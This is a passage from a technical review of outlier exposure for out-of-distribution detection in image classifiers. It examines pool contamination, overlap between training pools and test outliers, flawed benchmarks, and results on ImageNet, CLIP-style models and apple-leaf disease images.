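The sorting is imperfect by design, since 30% of the labelled images score below the lower mark when the method sets it. If known-class images in the pool scored like the labelled ones, 30% of them would remain among the outliers. A pool with 10% contamination would then have about 3% after sorting, assuming that all the real outliers fell below the mark. The sorting could improve in later epochs as the network becomes more confident on known classes.

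The table gives the results when every method uses confidence as its score. FPR95 is the percentage of outliers accepted. UDG and ET-OOD are the earlier clustering methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, unsorted pool | 50.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
| UDG | 36.2 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 79.6 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 96.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 |
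| PSA | 13.1 | 97.5 | 60.4 | 84.5 |

An ordinary classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 accepted 46.0% of outliers with an AUROC of 92.9%, so outlier exposure with the unsorted pool seems to have been worse than using no pool. This comparison may be unfair. The figures for MCD, another older method, match those in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which suggests that the older methods' results were taken from previous work while the ordinary classifier's were new.

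The 50.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 13.8% that Shen and colleagues report for the same known classes and pool. They fine-tuned a different network and didn't test on near outliers, whereas this benchmark includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Contamination can't fully explain the gap, because both experiments used Tiny ImageNet.

PSA works much better when it can set doubtful pool images aside. When it had to label every pool image as either known or an outlier, the share of outliers it accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.1% to 20.5%. Leaving out the uniform penalty in the second round of training raised the share from 13.1% to 29.0%. An ordinary classifier accepted 46.0%, so about half of PSA's improvement came from other parts of the method, such as the extra known-class images and an added loss that groups images of the same class together.

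PSA sorts the pool using the same kind of score that makes ordinary classifiers unreliable on outliers, so an outlier that scores high enough gets a known-class label. Training then makes the network more confident in that label, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next epoch. The choice of the upper mark is therefore critical. With the lower mark at the 10th percentile, moving the upper one from the 90th percentile to the 60th raised the share of outliers accepted from 13.7% to 85.3%. The headline result used the best of 27 combinations on the benchmark itself. Someone with a new pool would have no labelled outliers, so they couldn't repeat that search.

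## What happens when the pool overlaps the test outliers?

A pool can also contain images that resemble the test outliers. These don't harm training the way known-class images do, but they make the test easier, so a good score may show only that the pool happened to include images like the test outliers.

### Four degrees of overlap

The pool and the test outliers can have four things in common, listed here from the closest likeness to the loosest.

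- Images: the same photograph is in both sets.
- Classes: the pool holds other photographs of the same kind of thing, such as bottles.
- Source: both sets come from one collection, so the same people or programs gathered, cropped and shrank the images.
- Learned features: the network computes similar feature vectors for both sets, whatever the images show and wherever they come from.

Removing shared images can leave the overlap in classes, sources and processing unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted the CIFAR images from their Tiny Images pool and call the pool and the test outliers disjoint, which is true of the images. But CIFAR-100 has 600 images per class, while Tiny Images averages 1,056 per noun, so deleting the CIFAR-100 bottles would typically leave hundreds of other bottles in the pool. The remaining images also came from the same search engines as the CIFAR images, and the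 same program shrank both.

In this case the shared source helps less than it seems to, because the known classes of a CIFAR-10 classifier also come from Tiny Images. The labelled images, the pool and the test outliers all look alike in style, so the network has to separate labelled images from pool images by what they show. A shared source gives the network an easy cue only when the known classes come from somewhere else. Suppose one program shrank the pool and the test outliers, and another shrank the labelled images. A network that recognised only the traces of the first program would detect the test outliers almost perfectly, but would fail on outliers from any other source.

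Shared classes don't guarantee a good result either. Tiny Images contains many images of aeroplanes, dogs and ships besides those in CIFAR-10, yet training a CIFAR-100 classifier against it hardly improved detection of CIFAR-10 images. According to the density-ratio formula, the effect depends on how common such images are in the pool compared with the labelled data. Dogs are a small part of this broad pool, and some CIFAR-100 classes look like dogs.

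### A rule that keeps the classes apart

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues require that no class appear in both the training pool and the test outliers. They admit that the first version of the benchmark broke this rule, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". A classifier trained on pictures of bottles labelled as outliers can flag other bottles simply by recognising bottles, without having learned anything about unknown classes.

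TIN-597, the pool built for the CIFAR datasets, starts with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, because Tiny ImageNet supplies some of the test outliers. Another 203 classes, identified with WordNet as related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, were then removed, which left 597. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this second step removes both the known classes and the classes of the CIFAR-100 test outliers from the pool.

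The pool for ImageNet-200 was simpler to build. It is called ImageNet-800 and consists of the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues offer no pool for a classifier of all 1,000 classes, partly because they found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test outliers.

The rule depends on how classes are defined. Dog breeds are separate classes in ImageNet-1K, so a pool with one kind of terrier and a test set with another would satisfy it, although the photographs may be hard to tell apart.

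The rule also doesn't restrict where the images come from. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of ImageNet photographs, while the CIFAR images come from Tiny Images, so a network can do well by recognising an image's source. If it did, the gains on near outliers should appear mainly on Tiny ImageNet and not on the other CIFAR dataset.

The published averages limit how unevenly the gains can be divided between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, outlier exposure averaged 94.8% AUROC on these two near-outlier sets. Neither score can exceed 100%, so each is at least 89.6%. The ordinary classifier averaged 88.0%, which suggests some gain on CIFAR-100, though it may be less than two points.

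With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the near AUROC is 88.3%, so the scores for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet behind that average could differ more. If the Tiny ImageNet score were perfect, the CIFAR-10 score would be only 76.6%, so detection of CIFAR-10 images could even have become worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to the shared source, which makes such an uneven split more likely, but the average cannot prove that it occurred.

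On ImageNet-200, the known classes, the pool and much of the near group all come from ImageNet, so the network can't easily use an image's source to tell outliers from known classes. AUROC on the near group rose by only 1.5 points. This small gain fits the explanation, but the task also differs in other ways.

### The original results, sorted by source

Hendrycks and colleagues report every test set separately, so their experiments show the effect of overlap more clearly. Two of their classifiers used ImageNet-22K without ImageNet-1K as the pool. The table shows FPR95 in percent, counted as false alarms. "Other ImageNet classes" are the 800 classes of ImageNet-1K that Tiny ImageNet leaves out.

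| Known classes | Test outliers | Source shared with the pool | Source shared with the known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | Yes | Yes | 67.3 | 11.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Textures | No | No | 76.4 | 4.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Places365 scenes | No | No | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | No | No | 52.3 | 0.4 |
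| Places365 | ImageNet-1K images | Yes | No | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| Places365 | Textures | No | No | 84.1 | 49.9 |
| Places365 | House numbers | No | No | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | No | Yes | 87.3 | 87.5 |

A shared source is probably not the main reason for the gains, because the ImageNet rows don't show the best results. The pool has thousands of ImageNet categories, many of them close relatives of the test classes, so overlap could explain why the false-alarm rate in the first row fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. But the same classifier did even better on textures, scenes and house numbers, none of which come from ImageNet. The Places365 classifier also improved more on textures than on ImageNet photographs.

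Cropping might explain part of the Tiny ImageNet results. The photographs in Tiny ImageNet are closely cropped, so if the pool images kept their backgrounds, the network could have learned to treat a wide view as a sign of an outlier. That would help it detect outliers from almost any other collection. It would help least with the held-out ImageNet classes, because Hendrycks and colleagues also cropped those around the object where they could. The false-alarm rates follow this pattern, but the paper doesn't describe how the pool images were cropped, so this explanation is a guess.

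The Places365 rows are the strongest sign that the pool's contents matter. ImageNet photographs and unfamiliar scenes were about equally hard for an ordinary classifier to detect as outliers. After training against ImageNet-22K, the false-alarm rate fell by 21 points for the photographs and not at all for the scenes. One possible reason is that the photographs overlap with the pool. Another is that the unfamiliar scenes look too much like the known ones for a pool of objects to help. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the two sets of test outliers differ in both respects.

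### Is closeness to the pool the reason for the gains?

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the pool does not need to be similar to the test outliers. Their main evidence is the house-number classifier that learned from natural photographs to detect emoji. They report a similar result for handwritten digits, where a pool of Tiny Images raised the AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. In an experiment on movie reviews, they replaced a pool of Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and the average AUROC rose only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

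Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), however, argue in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that outlier exposure does so well on small benchmarks largely because the network's features for the pool resemble its features for the test outliers. In their main experiment, they train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300K Random Images as the pool.

#### The evidence from features

The researchers first recorded each image's strongest activation in the network's last block and plotted the distribution of these values. After outlier exposure, the pool's curve closely matched those of the test outliers. The curves matched less well for ImageNet classifiers with pools of scenes or web photographs.

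They then searched the labelled images and the pool together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. The neighbours of textures and scenes shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier came from the pool, but those of test images shown to the ImageNet classifier often did not.

Finally, they measured the distance between the two sets. Let $u_i$ be the feature vector of test outlier $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{im}$ be the vectors of the $m$ pool images nearest to it. With $n$ test outliers, the distance is

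$$D = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(u_i, v_{ij})$$

For example, if the two nearest pool images are 0.2 and 0.4 away from one outlier, and 0.6 and 0.8 away from another, $D$ is 0.5. Detection gets worse as $D$ increases. A second measure, which compares the two sets as wholes rather than through nearest neighbours, showed the same trend.

These results show that closeness and good detection go together, but there are several reasons to doubt that one causes the other.

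One problem is that outlier exposure can itself create the closeness between test outliers and pool images. Training gives pool images feature vectors that lead to a uniform prediction, and when the method works, new outliers get similar vectors. The search for neighbours used networks already trained with the pool, so the closeness it found could be a result of good detection rather than the cause.

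Another weakness of the ImageNet comparison is that many of its test images show known classes, which makes them examples of covariate shift rather than outliers in the sense used here. These images come from ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise or other damage to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. The nearest neighbour of a blurred dog should be another dog from the labelled data, so finding it there is little evidence of whether the pool suits real outliers.

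#### Changing the pool

A more direct test changes only the pool. Wang and colleagues did this with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. The table gives AUROC with confidence as the score, averaged over five runs. In the last three rows, the classifier was trained on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the outliers were the other CIFAR-10 classes or classes from CIFAR-100.

| Test outliers | No pool | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
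|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Textures | 91.4 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Places365 scenes | 90.8 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| LSUN scenes | 95.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 94.9 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| iSUN scenes | 94.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Average of these six | 93.4 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 93.8 | 99.3 | 91.2 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2 | 98.7 | 88.2 |

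In the first six rows, YFCC-15M kept 4.1 of the 5.2 points gained with the original pool, or about 80%. It did better than the original pool on textures and Places365 scenes. Its shortfall comes almost entirely from iSUN and the resized LSUN images, where the original pool may have helped by training the network to detect traces of resizing. Wang and colleagues stress the shortfall and take it as a sign that success depends on likeness to the test outliers, but these results support a milder conclusion.

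The Places365 row also shows that the pool can help without sharing classes with the test outliers. 300K Random Images excludes the scene classes, but training with it still removed about 71% of the error on scenes, where error is the gap between the AUROC and 100%. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, the full Tiny Images collection, which includes scenes, removed 69%. The networks and training differed, so the close agreement is partly luck.

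The last three rows look much more like an effect of overlap. With 300K Random Images, detection of unseen CIFAR classes improved by 4 to 9 points. With YFCC-15M, detection was worse than with no pool. The original pool and the CIFAR test outliers come from the same source, as Wang and colleagues' argument requires.

But it shares that source with the known classes too. YFCC-15M photographs differ in style from CIFAR images, so the network can separate the two by style, which doesn't help it detect an unseen CIFAR class. 300K Random Images doesn't have this style difference. Similarly, Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier accepted about half as many CIFAR-100 images when the pool was Tiny Images as when it was OpenImages. The benefit may therefore come from the pool being close to the known classes. Someone deploying a classifier can choose such a pool without knowing the future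 outliers, because they already have the known classes.

Telling the explanations apart would require test outliers that resemble either the pool or the known classes, but not both. None of the CIFAR rows has such outliers.

#### Same pool, different results

Other results in the same paper show large changes in detection that the choice of pool can't explain. Wang and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with the official outlier exposure settings, again using 300K Random Images. With the largest logit as the score, average AUROC on the six outlier sets was 88.0%, compared with 98.6% under their main settings and 94.4% for an ordinary classifier. Changing the training settings moved the result by about ten points, while switching to YFCC-15M moved it by one point. Any correlation across a handful of trained networks could easily reflect differences in training settings.

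With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the pool and the six sets of test outliers stayed the same, but outlier exposure raised the average AUROC only from 78.7% to 79.6%. It improved detection of house numbers by ten points and of textures by nine, but worsened detection of iSUN and both versions of LSUN. So a pool that helps one classifier detect a set of outliers may not help another. The small gain may also be due to training, because Lei and colleagues used the same pool on CIFAR-100 with a different network and gained 15 points.

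In Wang and colleagues' broadest test, detection did not consistently get worse as the test outliers moved further from the pool. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with YFCC-15M as the outlier pool. Each of more than 20 datasets was used in turn as the known classes, with the others as test outliers. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP was a special case because its original training had included the YFCC-15M images, and pushing them away from the known classes damaged features that already worked well. That is plausible, but this test still doesn't support the trend found in the smaller ones.

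A pool close to the test outliers should still help, because in the density-ratio formula, more pool images near an outlier lower its ideal confidence if everything else stays the same. But Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from this closeness. The fact that 80% of the gain remained after a change of pool suggests that a close match matters less for far outliers than they claim.

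### Training on the test classes on purpose

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much deliberate overlap can help. They gave the classifier a few labelled images from the classes later used as test outliers.

They started with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, already trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with thousands of classes. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, then trained a linear classifier on its features with 110 outputs, 100 for the known classes and 10 for the CIFAR-10 classes. The detection score was the total probability of the 100 known classes. This method is closer to adding a background class than to standard outlier exposure, because it doesn't train the classifier to give uniform probabilities on outliers.

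With one image per outlier class, the training set had 50,000 labelled images and 10 outliers. Each outlier was repeated 500 times to keep the classes balanced, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images. The table gives AUROC for the fine-tuned network and for two post-hoc detectors that use no outliers.

| Outlier images per class | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 as outliers | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 as outliers |
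|---|---|---|
| None, confidence | 92.1 | 97.8 |
| None, Mahalanobis distance | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| 1 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

Ten photographs, one for each CIFAR-10 class, cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues had gained almost nothing from a pool of 80 million images on the same pair of datasets. The networks are far too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows how few images detection needs once someone knows what outliers to expect.

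The result depends on good features. Without the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave an AUROC of only 88.7%, and 100 per class gave 97.7%. The network had also trained on many kinds of animal and vehicle in ImageNet-21K, so its training data partly overlapped with the CIFAR-10 classes even before the ten photographs were added.

Fort and colleagues found that even the names of the outlier classes can help. When they gave CLIP only the names of the 100 known classes as possible captions, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers was 69.5%. When they added the ten CIFAR-10 names and used the total probability of the known classes as the score, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. For images of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. This method has no outlier images to learn from, so its only overlap with the test outliers is in the class names.

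The experiments tested only classes that were in the training set or the list of names. They therefore measure how well a system recognises known kinds of outlier, and don't show whether ten photographs of cats, ships and so on would help it detect a new kind, such as a bottle.

### A useful system and a fair test

Fort and colleagues use this design because, in practice, a team may want its pool to overlap with future outliers. Teams that need very reliable detection may be willing to collect a few examples of likely outliers. A team that retrains its classifier regularly can also add each outlier it catches to the pool, so that the next version detects similar ones.

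A large, broad pool of web photographs is meant to cover what people will show the classifier. If it contains bottles and users later upload bottles, the pool is working as intended. Removing every likely outlier from the pool of a system in use would make its task harder for no good reason.

A test, by contrast, is meant to predict how the system will perform in use, so the pool should cover the same share of outliers in the test as it will in use. Suppose a detector misses 5% of outliers whose kind is in the pool and 40% of all others. If the pool covers 90% of the test outliers, the detector misses 8.5% of them. If the pool covers only half of the outliers in use, the detector misses 22.5% of those. Both figures are correct, but the 8.5% would badly mislead someone who expects the pool to cover only half of the outliers in use.

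Shared images distort a test in almost any setting, since users will rarely submit exact copies of pool images. Shared classes may be realistic for a service that receives everyday photographs, but not for one that must detect a new kind of defect or disease. A shared source is usually unrealistic, because in use, outliers reach the classifier through the same camera or upload process as everything else. If anything, they share their source with the known classes, as did the unfamiliar scenes on which the Places365 classifier did not improve.

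Splitting the classes by date can make a test more realistic. Fort and colleagues use a bacterial DNA benchmark split this way. Its known classes are ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, the validation outliers are 60 kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers are 60 kinds discovered later. Their method had an AUROC of about 77% without training on the test outlier classes, and 88% when they trained it on a few sequences from each. The improvement is useful to a laboratory that already has examples of the new bacteria, but only the lower figure estimates how well the method would detect bacteria nobody has discovered yet.

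A stricter approach keeps whole kinds of outlier out of the pool. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) did this in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* for recordings such as heart signals, sound and motion. Near outliers came from other datasets of the same type as the known classes, and far outliers came from different types. When the test used near outliers, the pool contained only far ones, and vice versa.

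Standard outlier exposure did poorly under this rule. It accepted 72.6% of near outliers in one archive of datasets and 76.1% in another, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% when using an ordinary classifier's confidence. Separating the pool from the test outliers may not be the only reason, because confidence was already a weak score on these data, with an AUROC of about 55%. Lunardi and colleagues got far better results from a method that compares features. In the second archive, a pool of far outliers lowered that method's acceptance rate on near ones from 6.1% to 4.9%, so a pool can still help with a type of outlier it lacks, although the gain was small. In the opposite test, a pool of near outliers raised the acceptance rate on far ones in that archive from 3.3% to 4.2%.

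## Does it work for larger classifiers, pretrained models and specialised images?

Most of the results so far come from classifiers with 10 or 100 classes and small images. Many classifiers in use have more classes, start from a pretrained model, or work on images that look very different from web photographs. There is less evidence for outlier exposure in these settings, and it is more mixed.

### Why a thousand classes make it harder

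Almost any photograph is an outlier for a classifier whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. But the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K include plates, poles, oranges and seashores, so an everyday photograph often shows at least one of them. This makes it hard to find a pool of images that show none of the classes, even in a labelled collection.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked existing sets of test outliers for images of known classes. One set consists of 1,000 classes drawn at random from the full ImageNet, excluding those that overlap with ImageNet-1K by name. Of the 400 images inspected from this set, 32.1% still showed a known class. In a pool built the same way, about one-third of the images would show known classes.

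With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the earlier formula, that would lower the ideal confidence on an unambiguous known image from 1.00 to 0.86, which is easy to allow for when setting a threshold. But a standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet-1K test images, so many of these images are ambiguous, and contamination harms those more.

Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their ImageNet-1K results for two reasons. They knew of no method using outlier images that had succeeded at that scale. And the obvious source of extra photographs, the full ImageNet, also supplies the images for SSB, a widely used pair of test sets, so the pool could easily overlap with the test outliers.

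Outlier exposure also has strong competitors on this task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, plain confidence had an AUROC of 85.2% on far outliers, while ASH reached 95.7% without an outlier pool or retraining. There is more room for improvement on near outliers, where plain confidence reached 76.0% and ASH 78.2%, but a suitable pool is hardest to find for these outliers.

### The ResNet-50 experiment

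Wang and colleagues tried outlier exposure at this scale, training ResNet-50 classifiers with either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC-15M, the Flickr photographs, as the pool. Overall AUROC was 82.7% with ordinary training, 78.9% with Places and 71.5% with YFCC-15M, and they concluded that the method performs poorly on large benchmarks.

The overall figures combine several tasks. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, bird species, car models or aircraft types. For the last three, the outliers are other species, models or types. Each task has an easy test and a hard one, in which the outliers are more similar to the known classes. The table gives AUROC with the largest logit as the score.

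| Known classes | Test | Ordinary training | Pool: Places | Pool: YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | Hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds | Easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Birds | Hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars | Easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Cars | Hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft | Easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| Aircraft | Hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

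The largest losses are on birds, cars and aircraft. On ImageNet-1K itself, the Places pool helped slightly on both tests. In the MixOE experiments, plain outlier exposure also made detection of held-out birds and cars slightly worse. A pool of scenes or holiday photographs gives a classifier little training in fine-grained distinctions, such as telling an unfamiliar warbler from a familiar one.

The overall averages also include ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, whose images show known classes, so a lower AUROC on them is not clearly a fault. The published averages of 78.9% for Places and 71.5% for YFCC-15M are also wrong. The ten individual results for each pool average 79.1% and 74.0%, so the damage was smaller than reported, especially for YFCC-15M.

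On ImageNet-1K, whether the pool helps depends on the score as well. Wang and colleagues give these AUROCs for the same networks.

| Test | Score | Ordinary training | Pool: Places | Pool: YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Confidence | 80.2 | 82.2 | 68.4 |
| Easy | Largest logit | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| Easy | Energy | 79.8 | 83.5 | 81.5 |
| Hard | Confidence | 75.0 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Hard | Largest logit | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
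| Hard | Energy | 75.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 |

The YFCC-15M pool appears to seriously harm performance on the easy test when confidence is the score. But the same network beats an ordinarily trained one when the score is energy, which uses all 1,000 logits. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the choice of score matters more as the number of classes grows.

Wang and colleagues blame the weak results on pools whose features are too far from those of the test outliers. This may partly explain the results, but the ImageNet tests also have a serious flaw.

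### When the test outliers show known classes

The ImageNet-1K rows in both tables use SSB. According to Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 53.4% of the images in SSB's easy version and 41.6% in its hard version show an ImageNet-1K class. They checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets and left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (50 kinds of scene) | 59.5% |
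| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to categories that match a known class under another name. For example, the Places set has a hayfield category, and hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Other images have a genuine outlier class as their label but also contain an object from a known class, such as a plate beside a table knife or a plane in a picture of the sky.

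A detector that recognises the plate and accepts the image has done its job, but the test counts this as an error. Let $c$ be the share of test images that show a known class, $r_{\text{out}}$ the share of real outliers that the detector accepts, and $r_{\text{known}}$ the share of the known-class images that it accepts. The test then reports an acceptance rate of

$$r = (1-c)\,r_{\text{out}} + c\,r_{\text{known}}$$

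Suppose half the test images labelled as outliers show known classes. A good detector accepts 10% of the real outliers and 90% of the known-class images, while a poor one accepts 30% of the real outliers and 40% of the known-class images. Every accepted image counts as an error, so the measured error rate is 50% for the good detector and 35% for the poor one, and the poor detector looks better.

One example in the paper is a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer correctly recognised the oranges and was confident enough to accept the image. A ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image. Under the test, the ResNet-50 counts as right and the transformer as wrong.

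Removing such images lowered a Vision Transformer's acceptance rate on the Species set by 25.6 points with confidence as the score and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance, the better score, improved more, so its advantage had looked smaller on the contaminated set.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the small gain from the Places pool. If the known-class images in the easy SSB set ranked like any other images of known classes, a detector that was perfect on the real outliers would have an AUROC of only

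$$0.466 \times 100\% + 0.534 \times 50\% = 73.3\%$$

Ordinary training reached 80.3%, so the network must have ranked many of the known-class images as outliers, perhaps because the known object was small or partly hidden. An average over the whole set can't show whether the extra two points with Places come from better detection of real outliers or from worse recognition of known objects.

### Cleaner tests, and a harder one

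Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO to replace these sets. They chose 64 outlier classes, inspected every image themselves with the five most likely ImageNet-1K classes on screen as a reminder, and dropped any that were unclear. Of the eleven post-hoc detectors they tested on NINCO, few consistently beat plain confidence across different networks.

Recent networks do much better on clean tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer, with 21 post-hoc scores and kept the best score for each test set. The network accepted 16.9% of NINCO and 12.2% of a collection of cleaned samples from eleven older sets. It accepted 33.1% of the uncleaned hard version of SSB.

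Their own benchmark is much harder. It comes from ImageNet-1K's validation images, some of which have the wrong label. A recent project to relabel all 50,000 images had left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar known classes. A third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 images showed a known class, left out 980 unclear ones, and kept 655 as outliers. One outlier shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that was originally labelled as an electric ray.

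EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these outliers, nearly four times its rate on NINCO. The best classifier in the comparison accepted 64.4%, and a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. With only 655 images, these figures are uncertain by up to four points, which is small compared with the gap between EVA02-L's two rates.

The images are difficult largely because of how they were selected. Each had misled the people who labelled ImageNet. They also come from the same source as the known images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. ImageNet's training images went through a similar process and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, ordinary training teaches the classifier to be confident about some outliers of this kind.

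Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test a classifier trained with outlier exposure, so their benchmark can't show whether a general pool would help with unknown fish that resemble known ones. It would probably help little, given the results on birds and cars.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model already has useful features for many kinds of image, so training it on a pool adds less and may damage those features. Wang and colleagues suspected such damage when they fine-tuned CLIP against photographs from its own training data.

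One way to protect the features is to keep them fixed. *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2025) does this in a system that labels each part of a street scene. It freezes the weights of an image network pretrained with CLIP-style training on about two billion captioned images, then trains later layers on street scenes, 30% of which have an object from an ordinary photograph pasted in as an outlier. Pasting also puts the outliers in the setting where the system would encounter them, so it can't detect them just by telling street scenes from other photographs.

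As with small models, tests of pretrained models may use training outliers that overlap with the test outliers. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fine-tunes a Vision Transformer with outlier exposure for five epochs, using the training split of the dataset that supplies the test outliers as its pool.

A pool of real images can also have only a small advantage over artificial outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* reports an experiment on a network that locates and labels objects. When trained with a pool of OpenImages photographs, the network had an AUROC of 90.2% on outliers from another collection, compared with 88.7% when trained with artificial outliers created in its feature space. The researchers had removed overlap between the pool and the known classes.

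#### Names in place of images

CLIP and similar models compare an image with written labels, so users can describe outliers instead of collecting pictures of them. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether they use outlier images, outlier names or both. Even the methods it lists as using outlier images usually make those images from known images.

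Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask a language model for the names. If horses are a known class, for instance, the request is for categories that look like a horse. CLIP then divides its probability among the known and the suggested names, and the detection score is

$$S(x) = \max_{\text{known}} p_i(x) - \beta \max_{\text{suggested}} p_k(x)$$

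with $\beta = 0.25$. An image with 50% for "horse" and 30% for the suggested name "zebra" gets a score of 0.425. The method, EOE, borrows the name of outlier exposure but involves no training and no pool. On far outliers for ImageNet-1K, Cao and colleagues report an acceptance rate 12.7 points lower than that of earlier methods.

Rozumnyi and colleagues retested the idea on their harder benchmark with eight models of this type. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted. SigLIP2-g is one of the strongest of the eight.

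| Outlier names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| 500 categories from EOE | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| The correct names | 13.8 | 6.0 |

For the fourth row, they asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every known class. This list helped far more than words chosen to be unlike the known classes, and adding the dictionary words to it made almost no difference. Poor tuning does not explain the gap, because they chose the best settings for the dictionary words and for EOE on this same benchmark.

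The last row shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the known classes. It is not a usable detector, because nobody would know the correct names in advance. A usable detector would need a good guess about which outliers will appear, and in outlier exposure the pool of images has to supply that guess.

### Apple leaves

Specialised classifiers often have only a few, similar-looking classes. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested several methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases. The pool was 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of varied photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC on three kinds of outlier.

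| Training | Uses the pool | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Outlier exposure was a large improvement on ordinary training, even with such a small pool. But adding a sixth class for outliers gave almost perfect detection of cars, textures and flowers, though the training data included none of these.

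Shah treats that result as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because the extra class needs labelled outliers, but outlier exposure needs them too. Both methods used the same 1,600 images and treated them all as outliers.

The comparison is still uneven for other reasons. The network with the extra class used separate yes-or-no outputs and started from the ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure fine-tuned the already trained leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The yes-or-no outputs raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% without any pool, so they may explain much of the difference.

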